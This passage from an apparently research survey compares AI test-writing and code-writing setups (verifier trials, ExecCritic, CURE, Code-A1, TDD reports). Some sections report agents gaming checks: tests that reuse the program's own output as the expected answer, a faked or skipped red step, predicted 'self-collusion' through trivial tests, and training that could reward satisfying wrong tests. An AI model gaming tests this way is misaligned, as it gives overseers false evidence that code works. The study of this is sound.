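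Starting from the specification also helped the Sonnet 5.5 verifiers notice questions it left open. Sion and April had deliberately left five points open on the documents service, such as whether upper and lower case count as the same outside the basic English alphabet. The verifier that saw only the specification asked about this in 4 of 5 runs, and the two-phase verifier asked in 3 of 5. The first asked whether an empty idempotency key is valid in 3 runs, and the second asked in all 5. The implementer and the verifier that read the program from the start never raised either point. This may be because a program already contains an answer to every such question, so a reader is less likely to notice that the specification doesn't. The GPT-5.5 verifier never raised them either, although it also began with the specification.

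### Correct programs that the verifiers blocked

The verifiers rarely wrote wrong tests, but a single wrong test blocks a correct program if every test must pass. Sion and April counted how many of the 15 correct programs each test suite would have blocked from release.

| Tests written by | Wrong tests | Correct programs blocked, first count | After the scoring fix |
|---|---|---|---|
| Implementer | 0.6% | 0 | 0 |
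| Sonnet 5.5, specification only | 1.9% | 13 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5.5, program and mutants | 1.0% | 11 | 6 |
| Sonnet 5.5, both phases | 0.7% | 14 | 8 |
| GPT-5.5, both phases | 2.3% | 4 | 0 |

Only 0.7% of the tests in the two-phase Sonnet 5.5 suites were wrong, but these suites still blocked 8 of the 15 correct programs after the scoring fix.

Implementers received complaints based on the wrong tests, but every program was still correct at the end. This suggests that a strong implementer with a precise specification can keep its program correct despite a wrong test, if it is allowed to dispute the test. In the probability model, b, the chance of breaking a correct program, was close to zero.

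The table also shows why "wrong" is hard to define. A test counted as wrong if it failed on the reference program, but the release decision depended on the implementer's program. GPT-5.5 wrote the largest share of wrong tests but blocked nothing after the fix, so its wrong tests must have passed on the implementer's final programs. In two runs on the documents service, tests that counted as valid blocked two acceptable programs. A Sonnet 5.5 verifier had written tests that required the service to accept passwords made of characters that cannot be encoded. The specification does not mention such passwords, but the tests counted as valid because the reference program happened to accept them.

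The scoring fix corrected a defect in the test harness, the software that runs the tests and records the results. Testers often write one test function and supply it with a list of inputs. The harness called every such function without input, so the function crashed on every program, including the reference. This defect accounted for 282 of the 323 verifier tests that Sion and April had counted as invalid. They noticed it only after the runs, although an implementer had diagnosed it in its reply to one complaint. After the fix, the comparison with the implementer's tests favoured the two-phase Sonnet 5.5 verifier slightly more strongly, with 11 faults favouring the verifier and none favouring the implementer.

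### The tester from another provider

The GPT-5.5 verifier caught fewer faults than the Sonnet 5.5 verifier that worked in the same two phases. Sonnet 5.5 did better on 13 faults, GPT-5.5 did better on none, and they tied on 33 (p = 0.0005). GPT-5.5 did better than the implementer's own tests on the booking service and worse on the other two. After the scoring fix, it was ahead of the implementer by 4 cases out of 230.

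GPT-5.5 used a little over half as many tokens as Sonnet 5.5 in the same role. Both models ran at their providers' default reasoning settings, so nobody knows whether GPT-5.5 would have caught more with more effort. Sion and April compared only this one pair and acknowledge that the result may reflect a difference in ability as well as the change of provider.

The trial gave no sign that a second provider's model catches faults the first one misses, which is the usual argument for using one. GPT-5.5 did not catch any fault more often than Sonnet 5.5 did. But the two-phase Sonnet 5.5 verifier missed only 10 cases in the whole trial, which left little for a different model to find. The programs also contained no misreadings, the errors that a second provider is most likely to help with.

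### A critic that works on surviving mutants

Otterson, who worked alone, gave the second model a narrower job. It did not write a test suite from scratch but filled the gaps in one that Claude Sonnet 5 had already written, in a loop:

1. Sonnet 5, the tester, writes tests for an existing Python module.
2. A conventional tool makes mutants of the module and runs the tests on them.
3. A critic receives the mutants that survived, with the changed lines, and writes tests to catch them.
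4. The harness keeps a new test only if it passes twice on the unchanged module, then runs the enlarged suite on the mutants again.

The loop stops after four rounds of criticism, or after two in a row that catch nothing new. No model judges another model's work, because running a test shows whether it fails on a mutant. The critic was either Sonnet 5 again or OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra, which costs about the same per token.

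Suppose the module contains the correct median function from earlier, and the tester's only assertion uses a list of odd length. The mutant that replaces `/` with `//` survives. The critic sees the changed line and adds `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5`, which passes on the original and fails on the mutant.

However, the loop cannot correct a misreading, because it uses the module's current behaviour as the oracle. If the module returned the lower middle value, the same assertion would fail on the unchanged program, and the harness would discard it as a wrong test. The trial also has no implementing agent whose mistakes a tester might repeat, because the modules came from existing projects. It compares two critics of a test suite that Sonnet 5 wrote.

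### An effect produced by cut-off replies

Otterson's first experiment used five modules, three from the author's own projects and two from popular Python packages. The loop with Sonnet 5 as critic caught 105 mutants that a single round of test writing had missed, and missed none that the single round had caught. GPT-5.6 Terra as critic caught five mutants that Sonnet 5 missed, all in one module, and missed none that Sonnet 5 caught (p = 0.0625). That is the lowest p-value possible when the critics differ on only five mutants. On three of the four modules that allowed a comparison, both critics caught almost every mutant, so the experiment had little chance of detecting a difference.

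An earlier analysis of the same experiment had found 217 mutants that only the GPT critic caught and none that only the Claude critic caught (p = 9.5 × 10⁻⁶⁶). But the harness had limited Claude's replies to 16,000 tokens and set no such limit for GPT. Claude wrote longer replies, and some were cut off. The harness rejected these and recorded that the critic had caught nothing.

The entire advantage of 217 mutants came from two modules. After Otterson raised the limit and reran the affected parts, the advantage on one module fell from 32 mutants to 0. The other module, which had contributed 185, never completed a valid rerun, so Otterson left it out. Each part ran only once, so chance may explain some of the change, but the cut-off replies probably caused most of it. The automatic checks missed the defect, which came to light when a sceptical review of the finished analysis looked into why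 those rounds had failed.

Chance affected the results because each version of the loop started from its own first test suite. Given the same module, the same tester wrote suites that caught 69, 168, 50, 62 and 65 mutants in five attempts. A critic that starts from a weak suite has more mutants left to catch, so a difference between critics may come from their starting suites.

### A second experiment from identical starting points

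Otterson's second experiment removed that problem. Sonnet 5 wrote five test suites for each of four modules, Otterson froze them, and each critic continued from identical copies of all 20. On average, the Claude critic caught 78.3% of the mutants that the frozen suites had missed. The GPT critic's average was 17.8 percentage points higher (95% interval 3.9 to 34.7).

| Module | Missed mutants that the Claude critic caught | GPT critic's lead (percentage points) | Suites on which the GPT critic caught more |
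|---|---|---|---|
| graph-guard | 50% | 44.0 | 5 of 5 |
| idna | 99% | 1.1 | 2 of 5 |
| packaging | 77% | 19.5 | 1 of 5 |
| rag-guard | 87% | 6.7 | 2 of 5 |
| Mean | 78.3% | 17.8 | 10 of 20 |

On the other ten suites, the two critics caught equal numbers. The GPT critic never caught fewer.

One suite for the packaging module accounts for 39 of the 66 extra mutants that the GPT critic caught. The harness rejected the Claude critic's first reply for this suite because of its format, and the second reply reached the new limit of 32,000 tokens. The Claude critic therefore caught none of the 40 remaining mutants, while the GPT critic caught 39. Without this suite, the gap falls from 17.8 points to 12.9. With a stricter method of calculating the interval, its lower end falls to 0.4 points.

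On graph-guard, the difference seems to come more from ability. The Claude critic caught 5 of the 10 remaining mutants every time, even in the three cases where the harness accepted all its replies. The GPT critic caught all 10 in four cases and 7 in the fifth. Otterson describes the mutants that Claude missed as changes to numerical tolerances.

The experiment used four modules, two of them the author's own, so these intervals describe those modules better than they predict results on others. Otterson preregistered the comparison as a pilot and gave no verdict on it.

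At about the same price per token, the Claude critic cost $11.14 in total and the GPT critic $2.01, mainly because Claude wrote 678,564 tokens and GPT wrote 100,545. A team that pays for its own tokens might well prefer the GPT critic for its lower cost, whether or not the two models make different mistakes.

### Why the results point in opposite directions

Sion and April compared Sonnet 5.5 with GPT-5.5, while Otterson compared the older Sonnet 5 with the newer GPT-5.6 Terra. Otterson's Claude model was therefore weaker and the GPT model stronger, and that difference alone could reverse the result.

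The two tasks also favored different habits. A verifier that starts from a specification has to think of cases nobody has listed, so thoroughness helps. A critic already has the list of surviving mutants, so a few short tests may be enough. The Claude model used far more tokens in both trials. It caught more faults in Sion and April's trial, where each reply could run to 64,000 tokens, and lost some of its work in Otterson's, where the limit was lower. Neither trial tested whether these differences explain the results.

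Both trials kept Claude as the partner throughout. Sion and April had no GPT implementer, and Otterson had no GPT tester to write the first suite. A GPT model that scored higher could therefore be usefully different from Claude or simply better at the job. To tell these apart, researchers need to vary both the tester's model and the implementer's. A better tester catches more faults in every model's code. If models have different blind spots, each tester should have particular trouble with its own model's code, beyond the trouble that other testers have with the same code.

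### Testers on their own model's code and on others'

Hong, Chi and colleagues (2026) came close to this design in *SWE Refactor Bench*. They had eight models move 20 real software projects to a different programming language, framework, platform or build system without changing what the software does. Of 520 attempts, 88 completed the move and passed a large fixed set of tests. Six verifiers then had an hour each to break every one of these 88 programs. A verifier succeeded only by writing a test that passed on the original software and failed on the new version.

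The verifier's model made a large difference. Two verifiers on Claude Opus 5 broke similar shares of the programs, 55.7% and 53.4%, despite different instructions and effort settings. The other four used weaker models, including Claude Sonnet 5 and two versions of GPT-5.6, and broke 21.6% to 26.1%.

It mattered much less whether the verifier came from the same family as the program's author. Verifiers broke 33.9% of the programs from their own family and 34.3% of the rest. Opus 5 gives a more detailed picture, because it wrote 38 of the 88 programs and also ran the two strongest verifiers:

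| Verifiers | Programs by Opus 5 that they broke | Programs by other models that they broke |
|---|---|---|
| The two on Opus 5 | 40.8% | 65.0% |
| The other four | 17.1% | 29.1% |

Opus 5 verifiers broke programs written by Opus 5 less often than other programs, but so did the other verifiers. Hong and colleagues conclude that Opus 5 writes programs that are harder to break, and that it does not test its own programs less rigorously. The relative drop in the break rate supports them, at 37% for the Opus 5 verifiers and 41% for the others. In percentage points, the rate fell by 24 for Opus 5 and by 12 for the others, which could mean that Opus 5 has some trouble finding its own model's mistakes. The answer depends on which scale is right, which the data do not settle.

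These verifiers could also run the original software to find the correct output, which most test authors cannot do, so a shared misreading of a specification could not mislead them. The experiment therefore shows that models of the same family can find each other's slips, but not whether they would notice each other's misunderstandings.

Cuadron and Gupta had ten models each review 2,180 programs, half of which contained mistakes that agents had made in ordinary work. The GPT reviewers accepted their own wrong programs far more often than those of other models, which supports using a different reviewer. But the reviewers differed mainly in how strict they were. Four Claude models, two GLM models and Kimi K3 accepted 77 to 95% of wrong programs, while the three GPT models rejected 41 to 58% of correct ones. The share of wrong programs rejected minus the share of correct programs rejected would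 be 0 for guessing and 1 for perfect judgement, and no reviewer scored above 0.15. Replacing a Claude reviewer with a GPT one would thus produce more rejections but not much better judgement.

The result may also depend on which model reviews which. *Cross-Provider Review as a Runtime Contract for Coding Agents* (2026) cites research in which Claude and Codex had unequal success reviewing each other, and some answers got worse after review.

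*When Does a Second Model Help?* (Song, 2026) varied both the context and the model, again with reviewers instead of test authors. Claude Opus 4.6 produced 30 pieces of work in Korean, ten of them Python code, and planted five errors in each. The same model looked for the errors either in the original session or in a fresh one, and three models from Google and OpenAI looked for them in their own sessions. Song scored each review out of 100 by combining the share of planted errors found with the share of complaints that matched a planted error.

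The fresh session scored 28.6 and the original session 27.1, a difference that could be due to chance. GPT-5.4 scored 32.3, also not clearly different from the fresh session's score, and the smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash scored 24.0. On code alone, the fresh same-model session scored highest, at 40.7, compared with 37.2 for GPT-5.4.

Claude and GPT-5.4 reviewers found partly different errors. One fresh Claude review and one GPT-5.4 review together found 85 of the 150 errors, while two fresh Claude reviews found 64 (p = 0.006). However, on the 29 pieces of work that also had two GPT-5.4 reviews, those two reviews found 76 errors and the mixed pair found 82, a difference that could be due to chance (p = 0.18). The gain over two Claude reviews may therefore come from GPT-5.4's ability rather than from combining the two models.

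Song also lists reasons to treat the figures as rough. A program matched complaints to errors partly by comparing Korean keywords, so it may have missed some of the errors found in one set of runs, where 20 of the 30 fresh Claude reviews were in English. The fresh Claude reviews also varied, finding 56, 37 and 29 errors in three rounds, and the comparison of pairs used the best round. No reviewer from another provider saw the original conversation, so Song could not measure whether a different model would resist the implementer's reasoning better than the implementer's own model.

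## Giving a repair agent another agent's tests, and training the two roles apart

Most trials of separate test authors counted the faults that the tests caught. In *ExecCritic*, Tao, Peng and colleagues (2026) instead compared how many real software issues an implementer resolved with and without a test written by another agent. They then trained the two roles separately. Other researchers have trained a coder and a tester against each other, or trained one model to do both jobs.

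### From an issue to a frozen test

ExecCritic consists of a test author, an implementer and a harness that passes messages between them.

1. The test author receives the issue and the unrepaired project, but no proposed repair. It submits a bundle containing a new test, the exact command that runs it, and a short contract. The contract states the input that triggers the fault, the expected behaviour, the evidence for it, and other readings of the issue that the test author rejected.
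2. The harness runs the test on the unrepaired code, where it has to fail. The test author has five attempts to submit such a test. If none qualifies, the implementer's first patch goes straight to final grading.
3. The harness freezes the first bundle that qualifies.
4. The implementer, which has read the same issue in its own session, writes a patch. The harness applies it to a clean copy of the project and runs the frozen test.
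5. If the test fails, the implementer sees up to 6,000 characters of output but not the test's code. It can revise its patch up to five times.
6. As soon as a patch passes, the harness submits it. The implementer can also submit a patch that still fails if it thinks the test is wrong. After the fifth revision, the harness submits the latest patch in any case.

The benchmark's own hidden tests then decide whether the patch resolves the issue.

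In one run, the issue required Django to check the type of an argument called `real_apps`. The implementer's first patch checked the type only if the argument was truthy. Python treats an empty list as false, so the patch didn't check it. The test author had written a test that supplied an empty list and expected an error. The test failed, and the implementer changed the condition to `if real_apps is not None`. If the implementer had tested its first patch with a non-empty list, the test would have passed.

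Requiring the test to fail on the unrepaired code screens out tests that check too little, but not tests that expect the wrong result. Suppose an issue reports that `median([1, 2, 3, 4])` returns 2. A test that correctly expects 2.5 fails on the unrepaired code, but so does a test that expects 3 or one that contains only `assert False`. Tao and colleagues acknowledge this limit, and add that the agents are independent only in what they can read and edit, and may still misread an issue in the same way.

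### The same implementer with different test authors

Tao and colleagues varied the source of the tests on SWE-bench Verified while keeping the implementer fixed as Qwen-3.5-35B-A3B, an open model. In the table, a test is valid if it fails before the developers' fix and passes after it. The last column shows results for the implementer after the training described below.

| Source of the test | Valid tests | Issues resolved, untrained implementer | Issues resolved, trained implementer |
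|---|---|---|---|
| No separate test | – | 61.2% | 68.3% |
| Qwen, untrained | 22.2% | 57.3% | 64.6% |
| Qwen, trained as test author | 62.2% | 64.1% | 72.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 87.8% | 65.3% | 73.5% |
| The benchmark's hidden tests | – | 69.4% | 77.6% |

When its own untrained model wrote the tests, the implementer's resolve rate was 3.9 points lower than with no separate test. The implementer worked in a separate context from the test author and could not edit the test, but these measures did not make up for bad tests. When GPT-5.6 Sol wrote the tests, the resolve rate was 4.1 points higher.

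The loss is about 20 of the 500 issues in each run, so the implementer must have broken at least that many correct patches. Its instructions warned that the test might be wrong and allowed it to submit anyway, but it evidently did not use that option well enough. In Sion and April's trial, a stronger implementer with precise specifications kept every program correct despite wrong tests. ExecCritic's harness also submits the latest patch when the revisions run out, even if the first one was better. Submitting the first patch instead might have reduced the loss, but Tao and colleagues do not report trying it.

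A straight line between the results for the two Qwen test authors puts the untrained implementer's break-even point at about 45% valid tests. This estimate is rough, because the gain did not keep rising at the same rate with the better tests from GPT-5.6 Sol.

The baseline implementer could run any checks, including tests it wrote itself. The experiment therefore measures the effect of adding a separate test author, but doesn't compare that author with an implementer that writes an equally strict test. The researchers generated each set of tests once and averaged three repair runs that reused it. They report no confidence intervals, and another set from the same test author could have given a somewhat different result.

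A separate test author that uses the same model as the implementer can help if the model is strong enough. GPT-5.6 Sol resolved 81.5% of issues without a separate test and 85.7% with tests that another session of the same model wrote. This result supports separating contexts on one model more directly than the trials that only counted faults do, although the team with a test author also used more compute.

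On SWE-bench Pro, a harder set of issues, the same arrangement raised GPT-5.6 Sol's score only from 61.6% to 62.3%, while the benchmark's hidden tests raised it to 73.4%. Tao and colleagues suggest that one test covers too little there. A repair in Pro must make an average of 14.43 failing hidden tests pass, compared with 3.03 in Verified, but each bundle targets a single behaviour. The harness stops the work once the implementer passes that one test, even if other required behaviour is still missing.

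### Training a test author

Because the untrained Qwen model wrote poor tests, Tao and colleagues trained one copy as a test author and another as an implementer. Training the test author on 5,000 examples of DeepSeek-V4-Flash writing tests for software issues raised its share of valid tests from 22.2% to 39.6%. Reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model towards answers that earn higher rewards, then raised it to 62.2%.

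During this second stage, the researchers ran each test on the unrepaired code, the developers' fix and up to eight patches already known to be correct or wrong. The test's accuracy on the patches is the average of two rates, the share of correct patches it accepts and the share of wrong ones it rejects. The rewards were:

| Result | Reward |
|---|---|
| No usable test submitted | −0.2 |
| Test passes on the unrepaired code or fails on the developers' fix | 0 |
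| Valid test, accuracy on the patches below 80% | 0.2 |
| Valid test, accuracy from 80% to just under 100% | 0.5 |
| Valid test, every patch judged correctly | 1.0 |

(A valid test earned half as much if the agent took many more steps than its quickest attempt.)

Under these rewards, a test containing only `assert False` earns nothing because it rejects the developers' fix. A test that accepts all four correct patches and rejects three of four wrong ones has an accuracy of 87.5% and earns 0.5. The test-writing agent is never shown the fix or the patches, which influence it only through the reward during training.

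The choice of examples had a large effect. The test author reached 35.4% with examples from GPT-5.6 Sol that left out its reasoning, and reinforcement learning then added less than a point. The DeepSeek examples included the model's reasoning, but the two sets came from different models, so the experiment does not show that the reasoning made the difference.

The training used only Python projects. In other languages, the trained test author wrote valid tests for 66.7% of issues in Rust, 58.3% in C++, 26.1% in C and 2.4% in Java. The harm from the low rates would depend on what is wrong with the invalid tests. If a test never fails on the unrepaired code, the implementer's first patch stands, while a test that fails on every version causes needless revisions.

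### Where the 11.4 points came from

The implementer trained on issues that the original model resolved less than 40% of the time. For each issue, it received feedback from one hidden test written by the project's developers. The reward was 1.5 for resolving the issue on the first attempt, 1.0 for resolving it after a revision, 0.2 for passing only the feedback test, and 0.1 for a usable patch that failed that test.

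The two trained agents together resolved 72.6% of issues, compared with 61.2% for the untrained implementer alone. Of this 11.4-point gain, 7.1 points came from training the implementer, which reached 68.3% without a separate test, and 4.3 came from adding the trained test author. The split depends on the order of the steps, since adding the trained test author first gives 2.9 points and then training the implementer gives 8.5.

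The 7.1 points are not evidence for separate tests, because ordinary training without practice in revision did about as well:

| Implementer's training | Resolved without a separate test | Resolved with the trained test author | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 68.7% | 70.3% | 1.6 |
| With revision practice, no bonus for first attempts | 66.4% | 71.4% | 5.0 |
| With revision practice and the bonus | 68.3% | 72.6% | 4.3 |

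Practising revision seems to help the implementer use a test, although part of the 5.0-point gain reflects a lower starting point. It did not help the implementer avoid being misled by bad tests. When given tests from the untrained Qwen model, the trained implementer lost 3.7 points, almost as many as the untrained implementer. This is unsurprising, because it had practised with developers' tests, which were nearly always right.

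When Tao and colleagues trained the implementer with generated tests instead, the final score was 70.9%. Under those rewards, a correct patch that failed a wrong test earned only 0.1, less than a wrong patch that passed. Such training could teach an implementer to satisfy wrong tests rather than write correct code.

The comparison behind the 4.3-point gain also did not hold compute equal, as Tao and colleagues point out. They ran an extra session to write each test, and the implementer took 13 additional steps on average in the 120 runs that entered revision. They did not give a lone implementer the same budget to write several patches or test its own work. In the CodeTeam study, a similar control removed most of the agent team's advantage.

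### Training one model for both roles

An alternative is to train one model both to write programs and to test them. *Co-Evolving LLM Coder and Unit Tester via Reinforcement Learning* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2025) does this with a method called CURE. For each task, the model writes 16 programs and, separately, 16 tests, and every program runs on every test. Existing tests from the training set determine which programs are correct. The model's reward as a coder depends only on those existing tests, so it cannot raise that reward by writing easy tests.

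As a tester, the model earns a point for each wrong program that its test rejects, provided that the test accepts every correct program. If the test rejects any correct program, the model loses a point for each wrong program that passes. Suppose 10 of the 16 median programs are correct and 6 return the lower middle value:

| Test | Correct programs that pass | Wrong programs that pass | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
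| `median([3, 1, 2]) == 2` | 10 | 6 | 0 |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2.5` | 10 | 0 | 6 |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 2` | 0 | 6 | −6 |
| `median([1, 2, 3, 4]) == 3` | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Simply giving one point to every test that all the correct programs pass would score the first two tests equally and encourage trivial tests. The actual rule gives the lowest score to the test that shares the wrong programs' misreading. The last test is just as wrong, but no program passes it, so it cannot help a wrong program win.

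The reward follows from a condition for choosing the program that passes the most tests. Let q be the share of tests that are right, s the chance that a wrong program passes a right test, and t the chance that it passes a wrong one. As the number of tests grows, a correct program beats a wrong one almost certainly if

q(1 − s) > (1 − q)t

and not otherwise. If q is 0.4, s is 0.6 and t is 0.3, the left side is 0.16 and the right side 0.18, so writing more tests makes it more likely that the wrong program wins. A shared misreading raises t. In CURE's experiments, s was 42.2% and t was 14.7% after training with the simple reward, compared with 36.5% and 9.1% after training with the full one.

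The researchers trained general-purpose Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 14 billion parameters. Training raised the average share of correct tests by 37.8 percentage points and the share of tasks solved with a single program by 5.3 points. When the models used their own tests to choose among 16 programs, they solved 9.0 points more of the tasks than they had with the same method before training. Training only the coder did not make the tests more accurate.

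The researchers also used a trained 4-billion-parameter model to write tests for two OpenAI models. The table gives average scores over the study's five benchmarks.

| Coder | One program | Best of 16, chosen with the coder's own tests | Best of 16, chosen with the trained model's tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.3% | 48.3% | 53.8% |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 59.2% | 64.4% | 66.2% |

The number of programs was the same in the last two columns, so the additional gain came from better tests rather than more attempts. Tests from a small model trained to write them were more useful here than the coder's own, and using that model roughly halved the API cost for GPT-4o-mini. The trained model differed from the coder in both training and developer, so it is unclear from this result which difference mattered.

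The CURE paper describes the method as needing no correct programs for training. As the survey *LLM-Based Test Generation* (2026) notes, CURE still needs correct tests to label the programs, so the coder and tester do not improve solely by checking each other.

Other joint methods separate the roles even less. *ReVeal* (2025) trains one model to write code and check it in alternating steps of the same session. In *Toward Training Superintelligent Software Agents through Self-Play SWE-RL* (2025), one agent learns both to plant faults in software and to repair them, which worked better than training it on either job alone. *Anchored Self-Play for Code Repair* (2026) found that in this kind of self-play, the planted faults drifted away from realistic ones when unit tests provided the only reward, so it tied the training to a collection of reference faults.

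### Two models with opposed rewards

Wang, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Code-A1*, argue that one model should not have both jobs if the tester can read the code. Suppose training adds the two roles' rewards together. Let P be the share of the tests that the program passes and V the share of the tests that are valid. The coder earns P, and the tester earns half of V plus half of 1 − P, so the total is

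P + ½V + ½(1 − P) = ½ + ½V + ½P

A suite of trivial tests that are all valid and pass earns 1.5, while a suite in which every test is valid and exposes a fault earns only 1.0. A single model would therefore do better by writing easy tests, a behavior the paper calls self-collusion.

*Code-A1* does not report training a single model that could see the code, so collusion is only a prediction here. The incentive to collude may also be weaker than the sum suggests, because the harder test suite still scores higher if training compares suites only with one another and uses only the tester's reward.

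Earlier methods prevented collusion by hiding the program from the tester, but the general tests this produced can miss a fault specific to one program. In one of the paper's examples, a function had to find every distinct set of three numbers in a list that adds up to a target. The coder's program passed the human-written tests but could return the same set twice. After training, the tester tried the list [−2, 1, 1, 1, 1] with a target of 0. The only valid set is −2, 1, 1, but the faulty program repeats it.

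Code-A1 trains two models, and only the coder's reward rises when the tests pass:

1. The coder writes eight programs for a task.
2. For each program, the tester reads the task and the program and writes eight suites of five tests.
3. The harness checks every test against a reference solution. It replaces wrong expected values with the reference's answer and discards tests that crash or repeat another.
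4. The harness runs the program on the tests that remain and on earlier tests for that task that programs have failed, which it keeps in a "Mistake Book".
5. The coder earns more for passing tests. The tester earns more for writing valid tests and for exposing faults that the stored tests miss.

Both models began as copies of the same Qwen2.5-Coder model. The table compares four versions of the coder by their average score on three benchmarks of short Python tasks.

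| Parameters | Untrained | Trained on human-written tests | One model in both roles, code hidden | Code-A1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion | 51.21% | 56.23% | 55.88% | 56.95% |
| 3 billion | 60.84% | 65.14% | 64.67% | 66.15% |
| 7 billion | 68.35% | 70.37% | 70.39% | 70.72% |

Code-A1 led the single model by 1.1, 1.5 and 0.3 points. These differences are small, and the results table has no confidence intervals to show whether chance could explain them.

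Nearly all of Code-A1's benefit seems to come from letting the tester read the code. When the tester could not see the program, the smallest coder's score fell from 56.95% to 55.00%, slightly below the single model's 55.88%, so using two models had no visible advantage of its own.

This seems to contradict the finding that test authors do worse after reading faulty code, but the conditions differ. During Code-A1's training, the reference solution corrects any expected value that the tester copies from the program, so only the choice of inputs matters. A test author working on a new task has no reference solution to correct its expected values.

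The tester improved less clearly than the coder. On a benchmark of test writing, Code-A1's tests were correct 1 to 4 points more often than the single model's, but their mutation score, the share of mutants caught, was 1 to 3 points lower at all three model sizes. When the paper multiplies the two figures, Code-A1 leads by 0.2 to 0.4 points. These results do not support the idea that opposed rewards produce a tester that catches more faults in general.

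The coder may not need an opponent during training either. The researchers had the trained tester write a fixed set of tests and trained a new 1.5-billion-parameter coder on them. This coder scored 56.75%, only 0.2 points below the one trained against a changing opponent.

*Code-A1* also compares its models with CURE's. Its 7-billion-parameter model scored 70.72%, while CURE's 14-billion-parameter model scored 68.05%. However, Code-A1 started from a model specialised for programming, which already scored 68.35% before this training, while CURE started from a general model. The comparison therefore provides almost no evidence about whether training two models works better than training one.

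Lee, Hwang and Lee (2025) also train a coder and a tester against each other in *Learning to Generate Unit test via Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*. According to their project page (2026), a 4-billion-parameter Qwen3 model trained this way wrote better tests than GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o, and the coder performed as well as one trained on correct tests. Like Code-A1, the method uses existing correct programs. Code-A1 has so far been trained only on single Python functions, so it is uncertain whether its results carry over to repairs in large projects, where ExecCritic is used.

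### Whether two copies of one model are still the same model

ExecCritic's two agents started as copies of the same model, but training gave them different weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. Both began with the same learned mistakes, which training could have removed from one, both, or neither. The test author was also trained on examples from DeepSeek and may have picked up some of that model's habits.

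The shared starting point did not prevent a gain. When paired with the trained implementer, Qwen's trained test author came within 0.9 points of GPT-5.6 Sol, although its share of valid tests was 25.6 points lower. This may be because many of GPT-5.6 Sol's additional valid tests were for issues that the implementer either resolved without help or could not resolve at all. The comparison cannot isolate the effect of using a different provider, because the test authors also differed in skill.

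How well tests catch errors depends on how often the test author repeats the implementer's misreading, the rate r in the earlier probability model. None of these studies measured r. Two copies of a model could have a low r if the tester learned the coder's typical mistakes in training. This could happen in CURE and Code-A1, where the tester trains on the coder's own wrong programs, but the tester could also learn only its training partner's weaknesses. *ATGen* (2025) instead trains a Qwen tester on faulty programs written by GPT-4o-mini, and *LLM-Based Test Generation* recommends freezing a trained tester and evaluating it on code from other model families.

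All these methods rely on something outside the two agents to decide which answers are right during training. ExecCritic uses the developers' fixes and tests, CURE uses existing tests, and Code-A1 uses reference solutions. The results show that copies of one model can learn to check each other when correct answers are available, but not that they can do so without this training. When the untrained Qwen model was used, the code got worse.

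*SWE-growth* (2026) similarly starts a fault injector and a fixer from one base model and gives them different rewards. Tao and colleagues would eventually prefer a single set of weights for both of ExecCritic's roles, because it would be simpler to deploy and each skill might improve the other. But they warn that joint training could lead the two roles to adapt to each other instead of to the task.

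## Reports from developers who separate the roles in practice

Most developers who have published accounts of separating test writing from code writing use ordinary commercial models. They separate the roles through instructions, extra sessions and file permissions rather than through training. Their accounts show how people apply the idea but are weaker evidence than the experiments, because most describe one project without a comparison and some of the developers sell the tool or consulting they describe.

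### Failing tests first

The simplest measure, which needs no second agent, is to add the words "Use red/green TDD" to a request. Simon Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about coding agents, gives this advice in *Red/green TDD*. TDD, or test-driven development, means writing a test, watching it fail (red), and then writing code until it passes (green). Willison recommends it as protection against code that doesn't work and code that nobody needs. He insists on the red step because a test that passes before the new code exists does not check that code. However, watching a test fail does not show that it expects the right result, a limitation shared by ExecCritic's frozen tests.

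Agents also don't follow the instruction reliably. In a Hacker News thread from March 2026, one user described an agent whose tests passed immediately, so it concluded that the issue was already fixed and moved on. The programmer Justin Searls, quoted in *Dual-loop BDD is the new Red-green TDD* (2026), found that agents wrote large numbers of unit tests to raise code coverage without making sure the program worked.

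*Prevent the Robocalypse with Claude Code and TDD*, from the consultancy thoughtbot, includes project instructions under which the agent writes failing tests, then waits for a developer to review and commit them before it starts on the code. A developer who reads the tests closely can correct a wrong expected value at that point.

### An experiment with test-driven agents

Birgitta Böckeler of the consultancy Thoughtworks tested whether TDD helps when one agent does all of it without a person checking. In *TDD inside the agent loop* (2026), published on the software engineer Martin Fowler's site, she had Claude Sonnet 4.6 write three small Python programs from scratch: a checker for medical appointment codes, a pipeline that turns raw data into a report, and an engine for loyalty points. Only some runs had TDD instructions, but all had to reach at least 80% code coverage. Claude Opus 4.8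 then ranked the solutions without being told how Sonnet had produced them.

The table shows averages calculated from her results. The mutation score for the medium task covers four of the six TDD solutions.

| Task | Instructions | Solutions | Tests per solution | Mutants caught | Tokens per solution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | No TDD | 2 | 59.5 | 91.0% | 120,000 |
| Small | TDD | 2 | 20.5 | 93.4% | 1,018,000 |
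| Medium | No TDD | 2 | 91.0 | 86.9% | 736,000 |
| Medium | TDD | 6 | 35.3 | 82.4% | 2,181,000 |
| Large | No TDD | 2 | 71.5 | 88.2% | 254,000 |
| Large | TDD | 2 | 21.5 | 85.4% | 1,239,000 |

The agents in the TDD runs wrote about a third as many tests as those in the other runs and caught a similar share of mutants. Opus ranked their solutions slightly lower overall. From the session records, it suggested that the other agents had planned the whole program before writing any code, while the TDD agents let the first test determine the design and never built behaviour they hadn't thought to test.

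The rankings are a rough guide at best. Böckeler included the same two medium solutions, both written without TDD, in three batches, so Opus judged them three times. In the first batch, Opus ranked the solution with 75 tests above the one with 107 and found no correctness bugs in it. In both later batches it reversed the order, and in the last it noted that the 75-test solution crashed on infinite values.

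Writing the tests first did not always keep the code's logic out of them. In the clearest case, the tests ran the program's own code to produce the "expected" answer. Suppose a function called `summary` prints the median of a list, and its test is:

```python
assert summary([1, 2, 3, 4]) == f"Median: {median([1, 2, 3, 4])}"
```

This test fails until `summary` exists and then passes whether `median` returns 2 or 2.5, so the red step would not expose the problem. In another TDD run, the program added a headcount to a total in dollars, and one of its tests expected the wrong total.

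Sonnet also sometimes skipped or faked the red step, or wrote more code than the current test required, so the next test passed immediately. Böckeler points out that when nobody checks why a test failed, the failure shows only that the agent ran the test.

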